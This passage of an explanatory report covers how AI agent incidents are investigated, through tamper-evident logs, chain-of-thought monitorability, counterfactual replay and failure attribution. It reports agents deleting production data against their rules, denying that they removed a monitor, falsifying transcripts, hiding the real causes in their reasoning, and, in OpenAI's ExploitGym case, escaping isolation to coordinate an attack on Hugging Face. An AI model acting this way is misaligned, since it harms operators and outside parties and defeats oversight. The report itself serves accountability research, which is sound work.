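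They recommend a blockchain when the parties to a dispute have not agreed on an intermediary, and consider a hash chain with write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. Cheaper alternatives include a timestamping authority, which signs a hash together with the time the hash arrived. They did not test these alternatives. Their own design requires everyone to know which blockchain account belongs to the recorder, so the parties still have to agree on that account in advance. For a company's own infrastructure, sending the latest hash to an outside auditor every few minutes would give much the same protection.

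Write-once storage prevents anyone from changing or deleting a file until a set date. This preserves the original log, while a hash stored separately can only reveal that someone changed it. An intruder could still present a false log from another location, so investigators need to know in advance which storage location is authoritative.

These techniques are mostly decades old. *NovaFabric* traces hash-chained timestamps to Haber and Stornetta, and the method for protecting log entries on an untrusted machine to Schneier and Kelsey. That method protects only entries written before an intruder takes over the machine, because afterwards the intruder can make the recorder write false ones. Speed is no longer much of an obstacle. The complete recorder in *Agent Flight Recorder* took a median of about 48 microseconds per event, compared with 20 for plain logging.

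### Records outside the agent's reach

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave the coding agent aider a hash chain and made its software write false records. In 14 runs the software left out a model response, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs because nobody had changed the entries after the software wrote them.

Software can also omit records by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts only one tool call per response. If the model sends three, SWE-agent rejects the response and asks for a single call, but records neither the response nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found missing tool calls in 19 of 28 runs of the unmodified software. They noticed only because their test environment kept a separate record of the traffic between SWE-agent and the model.

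When the two records are compared, an entry found only in the ledger suggests an omission, and one found only in the agent's record suggests a fabrication. With rules fixed before the runs, this comparison caught 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and flagged none of 84 clean records. On another set, people who read the records without the ledger recognised 37% of the altered copies and wrongly flagged 10% of the clean ones. The researchers had made the alterations hard to spot, so people might do better with clumsier ones.

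According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), staff from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, reviewed transcripts and found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of them. All the falsifications were small in scale.

An agent that can run commands on the machine that stores its log may be able to edit the log, stop the recorder or fill the disk. The recorder should therefore run on another machine under an account the agent cannot use. For the scaling agent, a proxy could log each request before forwarding it to the provider. In a survey of 16 agent frameworks, Dai and colleagues found none that kept a record outsiders could check without trusting the framework. An AI model assessed the frameworks, and a second model agreed that none kept such a record.

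*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that the user's system, the agent and the outside service each write their own records, linked by shared identifiers. A store separate from the agent would hold these records. For the server pool, it could hold the engineer's instruction, the agent's request and the provider's account of the resize. The proposal also allows each agent to run its own store, but according to the draft this requires more trust in the agent's operator. The document is an individual Internet-Draft that expires on 11 March 2027, and the Internet Engineering Task Force has not endorsed it.

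Services could also sign receipts for the requests they receive. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) describes Sello, a protocol in which the service signs a receipt, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log. If Railway had used Sello, PocketOS could have found a receipt for the `volumeDelete` request, and the agent's operator could not have forged that receipt.

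The owner finds receipts by searching for a hash of the token used, so PocketOS would have had to include the forgotten domain token in its search. The standard receipt contains only a hash of the request, so identifying the volume would require a copy of the request or a list of candidates to try. Figuera acknowledges that services could collude with the operator and have little reason to adopt the protocol. He also acknowledges that an owner who loses the decryption key cannot read past receipts. He measured only the speed of the cryptography.

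An entry in a shared log does not prove that the receiving service accepted the request. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) describes tests in which ten messages were logged before being refused for an unmet prerequisite. Its design therefore has the receiver sign a separate receipt for messages it accepts.

### Searching from effects to records

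Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that an agent's own log cannot establish that every action complied with a policy. If the log contains two approved actions, the agent may have taken only those two, or it may also have taken an unapproved third action and left it out. The log would be identical in both cases. Signatures and hashes stored elsewhere do not help, because they would cover the same two entries in either case.

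A single unapproved action disproves the claim that every action was approved, provided the approval records for the period are complete. Confirming the claim requires independent records that would reveal any violation. According to *Mandato* (2026), a design for enforcing signed limits on agents, an auditor can verify completeness from the log, its checkpoints and public keys. By Zhao's argument, this check can show only that no entry covered by a checkpoint has disappeared, not that every action produced an entry.

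To look for missing entries, an investigator starts with known effects and searches for the matching records. Suppose the scaling agent's log contains 40 changes for one day and the provider's log contains 41 made with the agent's credentials. The totals suggest one missing entry. But matching the request labels finds only 38 pairs, leaving five entries to explain:

| Found only in | Explanation after investigation |
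|---|---|
| Agent's log | The request timed out before reaching the provider |
| Agent's log | The change was in another Region, whose log nobody had searched |
| Provider's log | The agent's software sent a retry without logging it |
| Provider's log | An engineer used the agent's credentials |
| Provider's log | None yet |

The agent's log covers 38 of 40 known changes (95%) if the agent made the unexplained one, and 38 of 39 (97%) if it did not. Both counts exclude the engineer's change. For a larger log, the investigator could check a random sample of known changes. If 97 out of 100 had log entries, the true share would be between about 92% and 99%, with 95% confidence.

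These figures apply only to changes in the provider's log for the accounts searched. Investigators can also start from resource inventories, bills and customer complaints. For example, if the provider stops charging for a storage volume on Tuesday, there should be a record of its deletion around then. The logs also need to be independent, because if the same proxy supplies both, they will match and miss the same actions.

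A record with no match in another log does not always indicate a violation. In Zhao's hypothetical case, an email system recorded four messages from an agent's account, but the agent's signed log contained only three. The agent might have bypassed the log, the log might have lost an entry, or a person might have used the account. Zhao leaves the case undecided until another record identifies the sender, and treats an approval lost in a storage migration the same way.

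### Privacy, secrets and cost

Full recordings are best for replay, but they can contain passwords, customer data and confidential instructions. Redacting such data during recording keeps it out of the log. A recorder could replace the PocketOS token with a label such as `token-5d2a`, computed from the token and a secret key. The same token would always get the same label, so an investigator could see that the token in the file was the one used for the deletion without being able to use the token.

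Broad redaction rules can also remove evidence. A rule that deletes every long random string will remove most tokens, but it may also remove storage volume identifiers. An investigator could then tell from the log that the agent deleted a volume, but not which one.

Encryption keeps the data available to people with the right key. Bindschaedler and colleagues derive a key for each batch of events from a master secret, and a key for each event from the batch key. The operator can then give an auditor the keys to three events out of a thousand without revealing the others. But if a court compels disclosure of a batch key, whoever receives it can read the whole batch.

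Deleting one event's key doesn't erase the event, because anyone with the batch key can derive that key again. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore recommend destroying or replacing the batch key. But anyone with the master secret can use their formula to derive the batch key again, so the master secret would have to be erased too. An independent random key for each event would avoid the problem, although the operator would have to store more keys.

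An operator cannot delete a customer's data from write-once storage before the lock expires, even if the customer requests it. But if the data is encrypted and the keys are stored elsewhere, the operator can make it unreadable by destroying the keys.

| Choice | Policy replay afterwards | Run replay afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Redact a secret | Works unless a rule uses its value | Works if the replay redacts it in the same way |
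| Encrypt each event | Works with the relevant keys | Works with all the keys for the run |
| Store only hashes | Needs the inputs from elsewhere | Needs the full recording from elsewhere |
| Delete contents after a set period | Impossible unless copies survive | Impossible unless copies survive |

Different parts of a record can be kept for different periods. *aiAuthZ* clears old encrypted contents but keeps hashes and outcomes, and logs the clearing itself. The chain still verifies because its hashes do not cover the encrypted contents. As with Faramesh's seven fields, an auditor could then prove that the engine allowed the server-pool cut but could not recompute the decision. An operator choosing a retention period should consider how long damage can go unnoticed as well as any legal minimum. If an agent deletes a backup used once a year, keeping full records for 90 days may not be enough.

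### The Agent Audit Trail draft

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common log format for agents. Sharif, who works at CyberSecAI, published it in March 2026 as an individual Internet-Draft, which the Internet Engineering Task Force has not endorsed. The August revision expires on 19 February 2027.

Every record has twelve required fields, including the agent, session, action, outcome, time, and whether the recorder wrote it before or after the action. Each record also contains the hash of the previous one. Before hashing, the software arranges the fields in a standard order so that two programs get the same hash from the same record:

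previous hash(N) = SHA-256(standard form of record N − 1)

The draft makes signatures optional. It recommends an independent recorder for agents with stronger identity checks but allows other agents to write their own records. For systems that European law classes as high-risk, it requires a record of the permission decision before any change to an outside system. The recorder itself supplies the "before" label, so proving that the record came first would still require an outside timestamp or another log.

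Each session has its own chain, and the first record contains no previous hash, so someone can delete a whole session without breaking any other chain. The closing record includes a hash that covers the session, and the draft recommends storing a copy elsewhere, which would expose such a deletion. If an agent crashes before closing its session, the monitoring system should add a closing record marked as a failure. But someone could cut off the end of a session and make it look like a crash.

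When an operator has to erase a record, the draft replaces it with a marker containing the original hash, so the next record still has a hash to match. The marker shows that a record existed and what type of action it described, but not whether the operator removed personal data or evidence of a mistake.

The records exclude raw inputs and outputs, so the server-pool entry would contain a hash of the request rather than the target size of six. Replay would require a separate store of the original data. Sharif estimates that 10,000 records a day would take up 3.6 to 7.2 gigabytes a year, excluding this store. The hashes also protect the data less than the draft suggests, because a pool size is easy to guess.

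The draft's list of related standards wrongly describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a published standard on AI life cycles. Zhao lists it as a standard on AI system logging that was still in its final draft stage in September 2026. Operators should check the draft's claims of compliance before relying on them.

### Signed attestations of facts

A complete and unaltered decision record can still contain a wrong fact. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes that the source of each fact sign it for one specific request. The agent asks a central service, the hub, for permission to act. The hub returns a random request number and a list of required facts, which the agent collects from their sources.

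For the server pool, the monitoring system would sign the 35% utilisation figure together with the request number and an expiry time. The hub would check the signature, request number and expiry time, and check that no required fact was missing. It would then apply the policy. The agent could not forge the figure without the monitoring system's private key, and it could not reuse a figure signed for another request. The hub would store the signed facts in its log, so an investigator could replay the decision and see who supplied each input.

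The signature would prove that the monitoring system supplied the figure, but not that utilisation was 35% at the time. In the server-pool case, the reading was four minutes old. If the monitoring system signed it on request and set the signed statement to expire five minutes later, the hub would accept the reading as fresh. To catch the error, the hub would also need the time of measurement in the signed statement and an age limit in policy v41, which had none.

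The proposal is a single-author preprint with a public proof of concept and worked examples, but no measurements. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that facts can change before they expire, that an agent can pursue a harmful goal through actions that are each permitted, and that only designated actions require signed facts. The hub also has to be the only route to those actions, as with any policy engine.

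## Why the agent proposed the action

A complete, unaltered and accurate log may still not show why the agent proposed a change. The model produced the proposal through a huge number of calculations, which nobody can read directly as reasons. Investigators therefore rely on indirect evidence. They can ask the agent afterwards, read the reasoning the model wrote before it acted, or change one of its inputs and see whether it still proposes the same action.

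### The PocketOS statement

In the confession Crane published, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It had not read Railway's documentation, asked Crane first or checked whether staging and production shared the volume. It also quoted a rule against destructive commands in git, the tool that tracks versions of code, and wrote that it had violated every principle it was given.

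The model generated this statement from the conversation, which presumably included the rules, the deletion command and Crane's question. Any capable model could write a plausible apology from that material, whether or not the apology described what had led to the command. Someone with the full conversation could test this by giving it to a different model. If that model wrote much the same confession, the original would be weak evidence of why the first model issued the command. Crane has not published the full conversation, so outsiders cannot run this test.

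Some parts of the statement are easier to corroborate than others:

| Claim in the statement | What could corroborate it |
|---|---|
| The rules forbade destructive commands | Cursor's instructions and the project's rules, as they stood that day |
| Nobody asked for a deletion | The conversation before the command |
| The agent did not read Railway's documentation | The pages and files it opened |
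| It did not check where the volume was in use | Its earlier requests to Railway |
| It assumed the deletion would affect only staging | Reasoning written before the command; reruns in which the volume is clearly labelled "production" |

Crane partly supports the first claim, writing that the quoted rules are consistent with Cursor's published instructions and PocketOS's own. But the quoted rule concerns git commands, and the agent deleted the volume with a web request to Railway. The statement links the two with the argument that deleting a volume is worse than the git commands in the rule. The agent may therefore have had no explicit rule about volumes. If so, PocketOS would need to add one and also find out why the agent ignored the others.

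The last claim is the hardest to check because it is about an assumption. It would look doubtful if the trace showed that Railway had labelled the volume "production" in an earlier reply, and plausible but unproven if the agent had seen only an identifier.

Press reports differed in how they treated the statement. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) accepts it as a detailed analysis and says the AI did not hallucinate. The article also attributes to Crane a command to "clean up unused resources", which does not appear in his post. Such a command would be a fairly good explanation for a deletion. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* doubts that a chatbot can be expected to assign blame accurately just after playing a part in a major mistake.

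Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *'I broke something'* that a Claude Code agent also apologised, after deleting 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. People tend to believe a human confession partly because the speaker loses something by making it, but an agent loses nothing. Agents also make false denials. *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes an agent that removed a monitoring component during routine engineering work and denied it when the user asked directly.

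An agent's account is still worth collecting, since it may point to a file or an assumption that the investigator can check elsewhere.

### Reasoning written before the action

Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or call a tool. Unlike an explanation written afterward, this text was part of the model's input when it generated the command, so it could have influenced the command. It may still omit whatever influenced the model most. Researchers call reasoning faithful if it reports the factors that affected the answer.

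Researchers usually use hints to test whether a model's stated reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. In the version *CRoS* (2026) describes, they start with questions the model answers correctly, then add a hint that suggests a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a second model checks whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence. The score is the share of switches where it does. If a hint changes 50 answers out of 200 and the reasoning acknowledges its influence in 20 of those 50, the score is 40%. The questions are open-ended, so the model is unlikely to reach the suggested answer by chance.

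*Lie to Me* (2026) tests six types of hint, including a professor's opinion and an answer key in the question's metadata. For each question, all six suggest the same wrong answer, so differences in the score come from the type of hint. For an infrastructure agent, a comparable hint might be a statement in a retrieved document that a volume is unused.

The best-known results date from April 2025, when Anthropic's researchers tested whether two models, both since superseded, mentioned the hints they used to answer questions. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers, and the models often wrote false justifications for those answers.

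*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced an open-weight model. The reasoning mentioned the hint in 88% of cases, but the final answer did so in only 33%. In 55% of cases, the hint appeared only in the reasoning. This is a strong argument for storing an agent's reasoning, because an operator who kept only the final messages would lose that evidence.

The rise from 25% to 88% overstates the improvement. *Lie to Me*, the newer study, searched for keywords, so it counted passing mentions. It also warns that its hints are more explicit than those in the 2025 study, which may make models more likely to acknowledge them.

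*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) uses a stricter classification, which separates reasoning that only mentions a hint from reasoning in which at least one step uses the hint as a reason. For example, "the document lists this volume as unused" is only a mention, but adding "so it is safe to delete" shows influence. Hint tests can also be too harsh. Exame reports that Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in July 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without the model naming it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful on other measures.

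#### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability, which is how well a monitor can use a model's reasoning to infer what the model did. OpenAI had another model read records of test runs and answer questions about them, such as whether a hint had influenced the result, then compared its answers with the known truth.

Most of the decrease came from Astra writing less. Its reasoning was often shorter than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's, and more often empty or nearly empty. In several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer reasoning of similar length. It remained in the Destructive Actions test and in one about health questions. There, changing the input shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning contained what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". This is worse than an empty record for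 someone investigating a deletion, because the reasoning seems complete but omits the input that made the difference.

Astra is also better at following instructions about how to write its reasoning, which makes the text less trustworthy as evidence. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented the lack of this ability as reassuring. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives a success rate of 0.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking on reasoning 10,000 characters long. By September, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time on reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1% for Sol. The March and September figures aren't directly comparable because the lengths differ, but the gap between Astra and Sol is large enough to make the March conclusion outdated. Inc. Russia notes in its report on a later OpenAI study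 that the ability to alter reasoning does not prove an intent to deceive.

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* by Pachocki and colleagues (2026) concludes from two admittedly imperfect proxies that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. One proxy is how much a model can do without writing any reasoning, and some architecture changes increase this. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* describes one such change at OpenAI that lets a model compute for longer before it produces each token of reasoning. Safety experts quoted by Fortune (2026) worried mainly that other companies would copy and extend the technique until nobody could read the reasoning at all.

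#### Whether to keep it

The best reason to keep an agent's written reasoning is that its actions alone often don't show whether it made a mistake or a deliberate choice. An agent that deletes a production volume after mistaking it for a staging one leaves the same entry in the provider's log as an agent that deletes it knowingly. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that could read the reasoning also did substantially better overall than monitors that saw only actions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Mikulik et al., 2025) had recommended monitoring reasoning alongside other safety methods, but warned that the reasoning might not stay informative. OpenAI still monitors both reasoning and actions, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

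But an agent's reasoning can mislead a reviewer. In a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, which Exame describes, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI has not disclosed how many records were involved or why the reviewer got worse. Models from one family may miss the same things, so a different reviewer might have done better. Still, an investigator could sensibly form a view from the actions before reading the agent's justification.

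The operator may not have the agent's reasoning. Even Apollo Research, which tests models for OpenAI, had no access to Sol's chain of thought and had to compare Astra with an older model. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) reports that additional training made reasoning more informative in three models whose reasoning had deteriorated. Such training might improve future records, but it cannot add anything to existing ones.

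If the model wrote in its reasoning that a document described a volume as unused, the investigator knows which document to examine. The absence of such a mention is much less useful, because the document may have influenced the model anyway.

### Changing one input and running again

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, presents a tool for testing such influences by counterfactual replay. It starts from the state at a given step, which is everything the model had in front of it: its instructions, the descriptions of its tools and the full message history. An experiment has four steps:

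1. Restore the recorded state at the chosen step.
2. Change one element, or nothing at all for the baseline.
3. Let the model continue to the end, and repeat this several times.
4. Score each outcome and compare the rates of failure.

The tool lets the investigator rerun the model's decision, force a particular action, replace a tool result, edit the earlier messages or switch to another model. The investigator needs to run each intervention more than once because a single continuation could differ by chance.

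#### A worked case

In a hypothetical case, an agent that clears out unused storage deletes a volume containing production backups. Earlier in the run, it had retrieved a page of operating instructions containing the sentence "Volumes not attached to a server are safe to delete." In a test environment with a copy of the storage, the investigator restores the state from just before the model proposed the deletion. The agent deletes the backup volume in 8 of 10 runs with the page and 1 of 10 without it.

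| | Deletions | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Page present | 8 of 10 | 49% to 94% |
| Page removed | 1 of 10 | 2% to 40% |

These are Wilson intervals, the kind Shah's tool reports for rates. If the page made no difference, a gap this large in either direction would occur by chance only about 0.5% of the time. The size of the effect is much less certain. The observed gap is 70 percentage points, but the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 27 to 87.

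The result supports the claim that, for this model in this state, having the page in the conversation made the deletion much more likely. It also suggests that the original deletion depended on the page. If the two rates are accurate, eight in ten runs with the page end in deletion, but only one in ten would without it. At least seven of those eight deletions therefore needed the page. The probability that the original deletion needed it is then also at least 7 in 8, although rates from ten runs are too rough to make that figure reliable.

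The page was not the only cause. The agent deleted the volume in one run without the page and left it intact in two runs with the page, and in every run it had a credential that allowed the deletion. Removing the whole page also takes out more than one sentence, so the agent might have stopped because it had no instructions left to follow.

The investigator could run two more experiments, one removing an unrelated page of similar length and the other restoring the original page with only the sentence about unattached volumes corrected. If deletions stayed near 8 in 10 in the first and fell to about 1 in 10 in the second, that sentence would be the likely cause. The operator would then know to correct the page and look for other agents that had read it.

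The investigator needs a baseline of unchanged replays. The original run provides only one deletion, so without the baseline's 8 deletions in 10 runs, the investigator could not tell whether the page mattered or the deletion was a fluke that would rarely recur. A baseline with no deletions in ten runs would not clear the agent either, because the true deletion rate could still be as high as about 26%.

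#### Finding the step

An investigator without a suspect document may first need to find the step where the run went wrong. Shah's method has the model redo each decision in turn, keeping everything before it as recorded. Everything after the redone decision is also new, which complicates the analysis.

In Shah's example, a customer-support agent reads a message with a planted instruction to issue a refund, then looks up the order, decides to refund, issues the refund and confirms it. Suppose the agent issues a refund in 50 of 100 runs when rerun from the lookup, 50 when rerun from the decision, and all 100 when rerun from the refund call. Rerunning from the lookup changes the outcome only because it also resamples the decision. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which resampling still makes a clear difference, here the decision, and calls it the point of commitment.

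Resampling an agent's decisions can show where it committed to an action only if the agent could easily have chosen otherwise. If the agent always obeyed a planted instruction, resampling would change nothing at any step, but removing the instruction would reveal the cause at once. An investigator who gets no result from resampling should therefore try changing the inputs.

Some failures need two errors. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong volume only if it both picks the wrong identifier and skips a check, and each error has a 30% chance of recurring when resampled. If a replay keeps both original errors, the failure is certain. If it keeps one and resamples the other, the probability of failure is 0.3, and if it resamples both, the probability is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Resampling either error alone therefore lowers the probability by 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. These two effects add up to 1.4, more than the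 effect of resampling both, which is 1 − 0.09 = 0.91.

Shah divides the total using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages each step's contribution over every order in which the steps could be added:

- added first: 0.3 − 0.09 = 0.21
- added second: 1 − 0.3 = 0.7
- average: 0.455

The two shares now add up to 0.91. In Shah's test on a simulated case with the same total, the tool estimated the shares at 0.44 and 0.45, and gave about zero to a third, irrelevant step. It also found the decisive step in a simulated three-step run. Shah built both cases with known answers, which is the right way to start, but they are far simpler than a real agent's run.

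#### Simulated infrastructure

Shah's paper does not cover real tools with side effects, such as those that delete resources, so an investigator replaying a deletion has to supply a copy of the infrastructure or simulate it.

In its Astra tests, OpenAI removed the final turn from each of 54,218 recorded coding tasks and had Sol and Astra each produce it again. Another model simulated the tools' replies and could run code in a reconstructed copy of the workspace. OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, a category that includes deleting cloud data without approval, in 73 of Sol's continuations and 34 of Astra's. At rates like these, ten reruns of a typical task would almost certainly show no serious misbehaviour.

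The simulation was good but not perfect. A judge model asked to tell Astra's simulated turns from the originals chose the wrong one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Astra's reasoning contained signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models. A model that suspects a test may act more carefully than it would on live infrastructure. An investigator who removed a document and saw few deletions in a simulated replay would have to consider this before attributing the result to the removal.

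### Choosing which steps to replay

Testing every step soon takes a lot of computation. A trace with 200 events, two possible changes per event and ten runs per change would require 4,000 reruns. In *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*, Cha, Weon and Kang (2026) try to predict which events are worth testing.

The researchers removed events from recorded traces and replayed the rest to measure how much each event mattered. They then trained a small statistical model to predict those results from 13 features, such as how many other events depend on an event, whether it involves a tool and how uncertain the agent seemed. The data covered 163,815 events in 37 families of traces. The main measure, recall at 5, is the share of the most influential events that appear among a method's five picks.

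| Method of choosing five events | Recall at 5 |
|---|---|
| The last five | 0.29 |
| At random | 0.45 |
| Most connected to other events | 0.65 |
| Simple weighted score | 0.73 |
| Trained model, on unfamiliar families | 0.93 |

Choosing the last five events did worse than choosing at random, which matters because an investigator naturally starts at the deletion and reads backwards. The trained model improved most over the simple score on traces from coding tasks with tools, where it found all of the influential events and the simple score found none.

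Random selection finds 45%, so the typical list of candidates was probably short. An infrastructure run with hundreds of events could be much harder. Cha and colleagues also assume that a replay always gives the same result, and they adapted most of the traces from question-answering and coding datasets rather than taking them from working agent systems. They describe the method as needing no replay, which is true when using it, but they needed replay results to train it. In a smaller test on traces from a live agent, its rankings agreed less closely with the replays, but still more closely than rankings by connections alone.

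### Automated failure attribution

Other tools read a failed trace and name the step that went wrong. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) defines that step as the one with the earliest critical error that causes the failure. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) distinguishes step accuracy, the share of traces in which the tool names exactly that step, from agent accuracy, the share in which it names the responsible agent.

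The standard benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents. Of these, 126 come from automatically generated teams and average 8.7 steps, while 58 come from hand-built teams and average 51.6. Shah cites a best step accuracy of about 14%, which dates from the benchmark's release in 2025. Newer methods do better, including AgenTracer, a model trained for the task, and *FALAT* (2026), which searches backwards through the dependencies between steps.

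| Method | Step accuracy, generated teams | Step accuracy, hand-built teams |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 13.5% | 5.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | 38.8% | 19.0% |
| AgenTracer | 37.3% | 20.7% |
| Cha and colleagues, adapted method | 36.5% | 24.1% |
| *FALAT*, best setting | 46.0% | 29.1% |

Even *FALAT* picks the wrong step in 54% of the shorter runs and 71% of the longer ones. It names the right agent far more often, in 68% and 73% of runs respectively. Small differences in the last column mean little, because Cha and colleagues lead AgenTracer by only two of the 58 runs. They also trained and tested their method on different parts of the same benchmark, an advantage AgenTracer did not have.

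These tools tend to place the error at too late a step. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) explains that later steps can look more obviously wrong because they build on an earlier mistake. At PocketOS, the `volumeDelete` request is the most alarming line, but the agent had already chosen to solve a credential problem by deleting storage.

People could also reasonably disagree about the decisive step there. One reviewer might choose the decision to delete, and another the search for a token outside the task. *DeFA* (2026) uses 300 runs, spanning eight agent frameworks, from Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark in which some runs have several accepted answers. *DeFA* also measures how often a method comes within one or three steps of an accepted answer. This is a sensible measure for investigators, who can easily read a few neighbouring steps.

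Some methods use the correct answer to the agent's task as a clue, but *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that this answer is often unavailable for real failures. After a deletion, the investigator usually knows the harm but may not know what the agent should have done instead. At current error rates, a tool's answer is best used to choose where to start a counterfactual replay. When *FALAT* names the wrong step, it is usually close to the right one, and tools tend to name a step that is too late, so the investigator should also test the few steps before the named one.

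## How incident investigators use the records

An investigator has to start before knowing which records will matter, and some of them may already be disappearing. A sensible order of work is:

1. Contain the damage.
2. Preserve records before they expire.
3. Fix the scope: which agents, accounts, systems and dates to examine.
4. Build a timeline.
5. Reconstruct the permissions and the effects.
6. Test explanations.
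7. State what remains unknown.

The steps overlap. If the timeline turns up an earlier login, for example, the investigator has to widen the scope and preserve more records.

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 illustrates most of these steps. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to exploit known weaknesses in software. It meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. But many communicated through an improvised message board in Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI let them use, and many joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR estimates that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 took part in the attack.

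### Containing the damage without losing evidence

Containment comes first because an agent that still has its credentials can delete another volume while people are reading logs. But most ways of stopping an agent also change or remove something an investigator will want later:

| Containment step | What it can destroy | What to save first |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent | Anything held only in memory | The trace so far and, if possible, a snapshot of the running machine |
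| Delete its credential | The list of what the credential allowed | Its permissions, owner and creation date |
| Rebuild the machine | Local files, settings and unsent log entries | A copy of the disk |
| Restore the database | The damaged data, which shows the effect | A copy of the damaged database |
| Withdraw the model | The chance to run it again | The model and its configuration, in restricted storage |

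On 5 July, responders at OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory. They took it offline and brought up a fresh installation the next day. OpenAI writes in its technical report that it preserved the old installation's storage. According to METR, OpenAI also attested that the switch erased every message on the board the agents were using then. Both statements can be true if the messages survive in the preserved storage, but METR saw none of those messages and only one trace from before the switch.

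Two weeks later, preserved files helped solve the case. The agents had been keeping files in a user's account on an outside platform that OpenAI calls Organization 1. OpenAI removed the files from public view but preserved them, and found Hugging Face credentials among them. Deleting the files would also have ended the exposure, but it would have destroyed the first solid link between the two companies' investigations.

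OpenAI also deactivated and encrypted the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. This was reasonable containment, but it meant METR could not query the model, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. The investigators could read what the model had written, but they could not use counterfactual replay to test explanations of its behaviour.

### Saving what will expire

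Other companies may keep their records only for a fixed period that began before anyone noticed the damage. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) recommend that developers keep complete activity logs for a default period and extend it when an incident needs investigation. They also suggest longer periods for agents in riskier settings, such as those with access to a user's accounts. As an example, they cite Anthropic, which at the time kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage rules. Some approved customers had agreements under which Anthropic normally stored nothing.

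If an operator discovers a deletion after 40 days, the model provider's 30-day copy has expired, but AWS's free event history remains available for another 50 days. Because the provider's copy expires sooner, investigators should request it first, even though the cloud log is the more obvious place to look. If the operator has a no-storage agreement with the provider, the operator's own trace may be the only record of the agent's reasoning.

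### Alerts that nobody connected

A scope that is too narrow can make one serious incident look like several small ones. OpenAI's account describes three occasions before the attack when its staff saw parts of the same pattern:

| Date | What staff saw | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | None described |
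| 27 June | An alert about network scanning, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents using Artifactory as a message board and a route to other systems | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | An alert after Artifactory failed; responders found that agents had administrator access | Rebuilt Artifactory and closed the known routes; cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |

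Responders knew about the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response were unaware of the board and of the significance of the agents' communication during the repair in July. The repair addressed a security flaw but not the agents' tendency to look for one another and cooperate. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July.

OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. It does not say how many unrelated alerts its staff handled in those weeks, so outsiders cannot judge how much these three stood out. Still, searching past alerts for the same system and evaluation is an easy precaution. A search for "Artifactory" on 5 July should have found the alert from eight days earlier.

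Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July at 12:03 UTC, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI, and at 17:37 responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs. They had no indication yet that this had anything to do with Hugging Face. The connection came on 20 July, when the companies compared evidence:

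- Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found in the agents' files.
- The network name of OpenAI's Artifactory had appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.
- The same Organization 1 account had appeared there too.

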